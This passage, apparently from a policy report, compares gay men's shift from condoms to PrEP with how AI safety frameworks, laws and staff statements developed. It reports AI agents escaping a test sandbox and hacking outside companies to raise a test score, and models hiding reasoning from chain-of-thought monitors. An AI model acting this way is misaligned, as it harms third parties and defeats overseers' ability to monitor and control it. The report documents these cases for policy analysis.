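Jin and colleagues found that sex without condoms had become more common since the mid-1990s, but that men were choosing when to have it. They recorded 228,064 occasions of anal sex without a condom among 1,427 Sydney men between 2001 and 2007. Almost 93% were with a regular partner, usually one the man believed to be HIV-negative. Only 1.8% were of the most dangerous kind, in which the participant was the receptive partner, his partner ejaculated inside him, and he either believed the partner had HIV or did not know the partner's status.

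Many couples practised what Australian researchers called negotiated safety. Both men took an HIV test, and if both were negative they stopped using condoms with each other and agreed not to have unprotected sex with anyone else. Holt recalled that American researchers tended to treat condomless sex between boyfriends as a problem to fix, while Australians tried to work out how couples could do it safely. In the Sydney study, men who practised negotiated safety did not have a significantly higher rate of HIV than men who had no condomless sex.

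The 1.8% figure makes the men's behavior look a little safer than it was. Couples have sex often, so they account for a disproportionate share of the occasions counted, and nearly 30% of the men had reported some condomless sex with casual partners when they joined the study. The researchers also inferred the men's strategies from their behavior and didn't ask whether the men had meant to reduce their risk.

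### Preventive medication

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a course of HIV drugs that an uninfected person takes to avoid catching the virus. Two Australian states, New South Wales and Victoria, introduced it quickly through large publicly funded projects. Holt, Lea and colleagues (2018), in *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, used surveys of gay and bisexual men in Sydney and Melbourne to measure how condom use changed. The table covers men who had sex with casual partners in the six months before the survey.

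| Share of men | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always used condoms with casual partners | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| Had anal sex without a condom while on PrEP | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| Had anal sex without a condom, not on PrEP and not known to have HIV | 30% | 31% | 29% |

(The published count for 2013 is 1,360 of 2,692 men, which would be 51% instead of 46%, so one of those numbers is probably a slip. The fall is steep either way.)

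Between 2016 and 2017, consistent condom use fell by 11 percentage points and condomless sex on PrEP rose by the same amount. UNSW's *Lancet HIV paper garners international attention* (2018) reports that condom use also declined among men who were not taking PrEP, so men replacing condoms with PrEP does not seem to explain the whole decline.

These findings are compatible. Men who used neither condoms nor PrEP remained at about 30% of the whole sample, while men who had condomless sex on PrEP made up a growing share of it. Among the other men, the share who used neither rose from 30% to 35%.

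The surveys did not follow the same men from year to year, so the results are consistent with two explanations. Condom users may have gone on PrEP and then stopped using condoms. Or the men who went on PrEP may not have been using condoms anyway, while some condom users stopped without going on PrEP. Vogt quotes one of the researchers as saying that the data "suggest but don't prove" that men who were not on PrEP now felt freer to skip condoms.

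### Decay or sensible replacement?

Haire (2018), in *Fewer men who have sex with men are using condoms*, argued that the decline was predictable and nothing to worry about. Gay men had used condoms mainly to avoid HIV, and PrEP is about 99% effective at preventing it. If consistent condom use prevents seven in ten infections, a man who switches to PrEP and takes it properly is safer from HIV than before.

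The decline in new HIV infections in Australia supports this view. Obeng and colleagues report that diagnoses fell from 1,068 in 2012 to 555 in 2022, and that inner Sydney saw an 88% reduction, which they credit to PrEP and early treatment. Holt and colleagues likewise judged that the growth in PrEP use had so far outweighed the decline in condom use, though they thought it too early to know the long-term effect.

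Treatment helped even men who took no precautions, because a person whose drugs keep the virus at undetectable levels does not pass it on through sex. At the end of 2021, 91% of people with HIV in Australia had been diagnosed, 92% of those were on treatment, and the drugs were suppressing the virus in 98% of those, so about 82% of all people with HIV in the country could not pass it on through sex. A man who used neither condoms nor PrEP benefited from other men's treatment, much as free riders had earlier benefited when other men used condoms.

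PrEP did not replace condoms equally well for everyone. Anybody can buy a condom, but PrEP requires a prescription and regular care, and some recent immigrants to Australia could not get it at the subsidised price. Between 2010 and 2018, the estimated share of HIV infections that were undiagnosed fell from 7.1% to 2.8% among Australian-born men who have sex with men, while among those born overseas it went from 15.3% to 16.9%. Klassen and colleagues noted that new diagnoses among gay men in British Columbia had held steady while the province's total fell. PrEP also does not protect against gonorrhoea or chlamydia, and a specialist quoted in HCPLive's *Introduction of PrEP Coincides With Drop in Condom Use* suggested promoting condoms mainly to prevent such infections.

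Each reading fits a different period. The American relapse of the early 1990s was decay, because men gave up condoms when they had little else to protect them. The fall in condom use in Australia after 2013 was mostly replacement, with some decay among men who had stopped using condoms and were not on PrEP.

Men's opinions changed more slowly than their behaviour. In 2017 Holt said that most people still seemed to equate safe sex with condoms, and that men on PrEP reported being rejected by partners who thought them disreputable. In the United States some critics called men on PrEP "Truvada whores", after the drug's brand name. Yet men who took PrEP instead of using condoms were better protected from HIV than many who followed the old rule.

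i-Base, a British HIV information charity, pointed out that condoms might become important again if PrEP use dropped. Gay men would then have to re-establish the code without most of the fear that helped create it. Unlike the code, PrEP also depends on governments or insurers continuing to pay.

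## Have AI companies set safety norms before the law did?

AI companies had been publishing safety rules for about two years before any law required them to. The most important kind is the safety framework, a developer's policy on dangerous AI abilities. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. In its original framework, Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

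### The first frameworks

The idea came partly from outside the companies. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been advising several organisations on what it called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means building more capable models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy, a developer says how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop until those protections improved.

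METR thought a good policy needed five parts. The developer names the AI abilities that would make it unsafe to continue development, the protections it would need by the time those abilities appear, and the tests that would give early warning of them. It says whether it is prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections quickly. It also explains how outsiders can check that it is following the policy, and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

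METR's page is dated 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy, so the evaluator and the company were evidently working on the idea at the same time. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and a month later it reworded the page because some readers mistakenly thought METR was proposing them as a substitute for regulation. It hoped companies would try out tests and procedures on themselves, and that regulators could later adopt the ones that worked and hire the people who had run them.

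### How a threshold works

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is a good example, because a model has triggered it. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests new models for this ability and must apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to any that have it.

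Some of these protections stop customers from misusing the model. Classifiers, which are separate programs, check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some trusted users and pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. Other protections make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training it. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without any classifiers. Under the original policy, Anthropic had to hold back a model that crossed the threshold until both kinds of protection were ready.

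Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it wasn't sure that any model had reached the capability threshold that required them. In the post announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

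Anthropic took the precaution without waiting for proof, like the gay men who used condoms before there was a test for HIV. It reported that the burden of doing so was reasonable.

### Other developers and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging them. The policy probably helped, but politicians were also encouraging companies to adopt such frameworks. According to METR's page, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, were already talking about responsible scaling in 2023. The British government also asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November.

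At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured a common set of promises from AI companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the promises drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twenty companies eventually signed, including Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese developers.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main commitments. Each company was to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

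That promise is strong as written, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking it. The companies had also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. As of November 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

### Frameworks become law

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York then took up the framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The table shows how the idea moved from company policy to statute.

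| Date | Text | Who wrote it | Main requirements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic, with ideas from METR | Test for dangerous abilities; pause if protections fall behind | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | British and South Korean governments, drawing on company frameworks | Publish a framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | None |
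| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Independent experts working for the European Commission | Write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office; go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria | None for refusing to sign; fines of up to 3% of world turnover for breaking the AI Act behind it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State senator Scott Wiener | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
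| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, state legislators, with changes by Governor Kathy Hochul | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU code falls between a voluntary norm and a law. A developer can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but the EU's AI Act still requires the developer to assess and reduce the most serious risks of its models. Signing the code is the simplest way to show compliance. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect a year later.

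California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Its framework rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The state's attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its own framework, which previously risked mainly embarrassment. The million-dollar fine is modest, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

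The statutes leave most of the substance to the companies. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't say where they should be. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It is as if a state in 1985 had ordered every bathhouse to write its own safe-sex rules, post them and follow them. Such an order would have been useful, because customers could have compared the rules and complained when an owner broke them, but an owner could have complied by writing very weak rules.

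Legislators in both states had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but Hochul's changes removed it.

### How well companies have kept their promises

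The first large set of voluntary promises came before the frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct.

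OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 66%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Companies that had signed the commitments earlier also tended to score higher. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, for which eleven of the sixteen got zero.

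The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most attention from journalists. Scoring by public disclosure also favors companies that write a lot about safety, and a company that protects its model weights well without disclosing how would get no credit for it.

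*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

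Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more damning finding is that a company could reach 54%, three times the median, just by adopting the best practices its competitors already use.

These scores are weak evidence of whether companies obey their frameworks when doing so is against their interests. Outsiders have rarely been able to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks are recent, little information about compliance is public, and there are no standard external audits. Most frameworks also lack numerical risk limits like those that aviation and nuclear regulators use. Researchers studying gay men in the 1980s could compare the men's accounts with gonorrhoea cases and stored blood, but nobody has an equivalent check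 on what AI developers report about themselves.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The hardest promise to keep was to pause training. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, although it was never absolute. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required protections if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

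Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and, separately, what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The two lists are similar for the weapons threshold described earlier, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations, but they differ much more for the most advanced systems. One threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even users backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all important development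 work, test the model's behaviour and publish the results, but it does not guarantee that the model will be safe enough.

Anthropic added some duties at the same time. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and explain any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts have to review these reports in certain circumstances, though the models it had in February did not yet require this. It also has to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress on them. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. It had listed three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

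Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

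Anthropic also argued that its thresholds had not worked as intended. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the results on biology were ambiguous, which made it hard to argue that others should act. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. RAND, an American research institute, had judged in a report that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

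That last point is to the company's credit, because quietly weakening the definitions would have attracted much less attention. The argument about competitors is harder to judge. If Anthropic paused alone and its rivals ignored it, the world might well gain nothing. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had required a serious sacrifice.

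Critics could also point out that METR foresaw the problem in its original proposal. METR suggested that a developer might sometimes continue if its rivals' work was creating unacceptable risks, but only after it had exhausted the alternatives, including campaigning hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Such a dramatic announcement might have prompted a government to step in. Under version 3.0, a reader has to look for the same information in a risk report's description of a gap between two lists.

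Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *TIME* that he found the change understandable but worried about losing fixed triggers, because danger could then build gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm. Anthropic would reply that the triggers had not been giving much warning.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks were too high, with no exception for what competitors did. The Seoul text let each company decide which risks were intolerable, so Anthropic could avoid the conflict by redefining them, but in that case the promise never constrained it much.

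California's law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic made the change, but the law did not prevent it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The law requires a company to follow the framework it has published under the law, but does not stop it from withdrawing a more demanding voluntary promise.

### Where federal rules stand in December 2026

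The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, but the federal government has become much more involved during 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Developers can decline. *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing system.

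The government may have more control in practice than the order implies. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told it that the administration did not approve releases.

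The administration finished a testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the public did not know which models it covered. A developer may feel unable to refuse, yet outsiders cannot read the rules or check whether officials apply them evenly, so the framework is neither advice nor a binding rule in the ordinary sense.

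In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give their safety staff enough authority, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement had no means of enforcement and that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign this one.

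The agreement originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. External audits could fill the gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified. However, the companies will choose their own auditors, the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

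Members of Congress have proposed going much further, but none of their three main proposals is law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed that version's requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the revised one.

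Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have independent organisations do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how quickly a developer increased its models' abilities. This limit would be close to the pause Anthropic said it could not commit to alone, but it could apply to every American developer at once.

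### A template for the law, or a way to avoid it?

Supporters of voluntary rules can point out that a law soon followed them. California had an enforceable law on safety frameworks two years and three months after Anthropic published the first one, while the CDC took three years and eight months after *Play Fair!* to give firm advice on condoms. Legislators did not have to invent the requirement, and they could see that companies were able to meet it. Anthropic endorsed the California bill. To that extent, voluntary policies were the testbed for regulation that METR had hoped for in 2023.

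Supporters of the latest White House agreement see similar advantages. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) describes the agreement as a path to self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves questions unanswered.

But the CDC eventually recommended condoms, while California mainly required companies to have a policy. The companies still decide how dangerous a model has to be before they act and, in most cases, what they will do. If legislators had started without the companies' frameworks, they might have written something closer to SB 1047, with a legal limit on what a company could release. Legislators in California and New York did write such limits, though, and governors removed them.

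It is harder to show that voluntary promises caused the delay in Congress. Trump opposes federal legislation and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" when he announced the September agreement, which suggests that the promises at least gave him a convenient alternative. But House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the deadlock on rapid technical change and a lack of consensus. An administration that wanted to avoid regulating AI would probably also have found other reasons. Not all the companies have used their frameworks to argue against laws. Anthropic says in its policy that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed every relevant developer.

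Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" between developers will reduce the risks. The political philosopher Rob Reich argued in a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022) that a company's own code does little good unless the whole industry adopts it, because the bad practices continue elsewhere. He contrasted AI with gene editing, where scientists ostracised a colleague who had edited human embryos, and China later imprisoned him.

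By Reich's standard, the record is mixed. Publishing a framework has become normal among the leading American developers, and a large one that refused would now look odd and break California law. Stopping work on a dangerous model never became normal. Only the EU code comes close to requiring it, and under that code the company sets the criteria. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, so American developers would still work largely to thresholds they chose themselves until about the middle of 2028.

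## What have AI staff, practitioners and users written for themselves?

Safety frameworks come from company management, but the men who wrote the first safe-sex guides were not managing anyone. They were in danger themselves and wrote for others in the same danger, and readers could follow their advice that night without anyone's permission. People who work on AI, build products with it or talk to it every day have also written about its dangers, and some of their texts resemble *Play Fair!* much more than others do.

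### A statement by 1,171 employees

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures soon after release.

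The signers were mainly worried about automated research. Leading companies believe they may soon have AI that can do the work of AI researchers, and if such systems build better systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might then need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

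The 1,134 AI staff wanted the means to slow AI down later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The means might include ways for rival countries to check on each other's largest training runs, though the staff's statement doesn't list any tools.

Company leaders also signed it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond.

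Even so, many signers stayed anonymous. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134, or nearly a quarter. Some may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the statement, and others may have wanted privacy. The total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison later saw it.

An engineer who signed the statement could not set the pace of development himself. A chief executive has more power, but Amodei signed five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone. Anthropic's stated reason was the same competitive pressure that the statement describes. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

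John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted more than a request to Washington. He wrote that he would like companies to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the government got involved. That would be self-governance, but it would require the companies to act together.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI companies agreeing together to restrain themselves would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. He thinks the technical tools can be built, but that political will and legal protection are missing. So there was a practical reason to address the government first, whatever the companies' motives.

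The statement has had some influence on what executives say. By early October, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed him. But September's White House agreement did not address the pace of development. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the signers wanted, because it would limit how fast a developer's models improve.

### The right to warn

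An earlier group of employees had made the more basic request to be allowed to talk. In May 2024 journalists revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI soon said it would not enforce these agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

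They asked companies to commit to four principles, which VentureBeat described as protecting whistleblowers and critics.

- A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money.
- It would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.
- It would let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
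- If other channels had failed, it would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signers thought they needed it because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

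In 2024, all four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 gave their names, but this is weak evidence that speaking out had become safer, because many of them were signing something their employers liked, while the 2024 signers were criticising their employers.

Like the Denver Principles, the 2024 letter was a demand to be heard by people with more power, and it had some similar success. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. The letter did not include practical steps for an employee who had noticed something dangerous.

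### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Researchers came closer to writing advice for their own colleagues in July 2025. Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can supervise the models by reading it. If the reasoning includes a plan to cheat on a programming task, a person or a second program reading along can catch it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several institutes, argued that reading a model's written reasoning is a useful but fragile way to monitor it. Future models might reason without writing much down, or write reasoning that reveals less of what they are doing. The paper recommended that developers measure how well this monitoring works on their models, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding how to train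 and release models.

These writers had more power to follow their own advice than most AI employees who sign statements. Some of them trained models or designed the tests. Co-author Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could influence what one of the largest developers built.

OpenAI has largely complied with the request to publish. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, devotes about 27 pages to monitorability and includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Readers can learn much more about the model's monitorability than about how most developers protect their model weights.

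Efforts to keep models' reasoning readable have gone worse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers complained that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki himself has called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded from indirect measures that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

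Mills (2026) suggested in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models might be getting both safer and harder to monitor. But a developer that can read less of a model's reasoning has less evidence that the model is safe, so it would need to find other evidence.

OpenAI's record is little evidence about other developers, but it suggests that the paper's advice to measure monitorability is easier to follow than its advice to preserve it. Measuring monitorability takes staff time, and publishing a bad result is embarrassing. Preserving it might mean giving up a design that makes models more capable while a competitor uses it. Mikita Balesni, one of the paper's lead authors, later worked at OpenAI on cross-company commitments to prevent this, and then lost his job.

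### What protects staff who speak out?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was another lead author of the 2025 paper, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

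OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about speaking out. OpenAI gave no further details.

Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the July hacking. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had shared material with people outside the company while working on the monitoring commitments, and said he had removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking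 information for a press story about new designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't settle this. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and many employers would be strict about an executive's email. But according to the researchers, OpenAI was making its policies for the investigation as it went along, so an employee could have broken a rule without knowing it existed. Either way, other employees who want to talk to outside experts will now be more careful. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

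Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally.

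This new law gives a safety researcher a good claim to protection for calling the attorney general but much less for calling a journalist, and it probably doesn't cover talking to an independent evaluator like METR. Most engineers who train models don't have safety jobs, so it may not cover them at all, although older California law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct.

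The job market may protect a well-known AI researcher better than the statute does, because someone who can find another well-paid job within weeks risks less by angering an employer. This helps less if the researcher is on a work visa or hopes to keep working on the most advanced models, which only a few companies have.

### Leaving, and the case for staying

Staff who think their company is too dangerous to work for can resign, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his announcement that "neither company is acting responsibly" and reports that he was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move quickly,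 though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who still worked at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more intelligent than people.

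Public attention to AI risk then surged, helped by chief executives calling for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon's resignation probably mattered more as a message than as a loss of labour, since Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left about a month later. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay he wrote for *The Atlantic*. Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works when an error could be catastrophic. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He called the culture at OpenAI "broken"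 in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had some evidence for this, having cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson's supporters could answer that a nuclear operator does not get to decide by itself whether its reactor has passed its safety tests.

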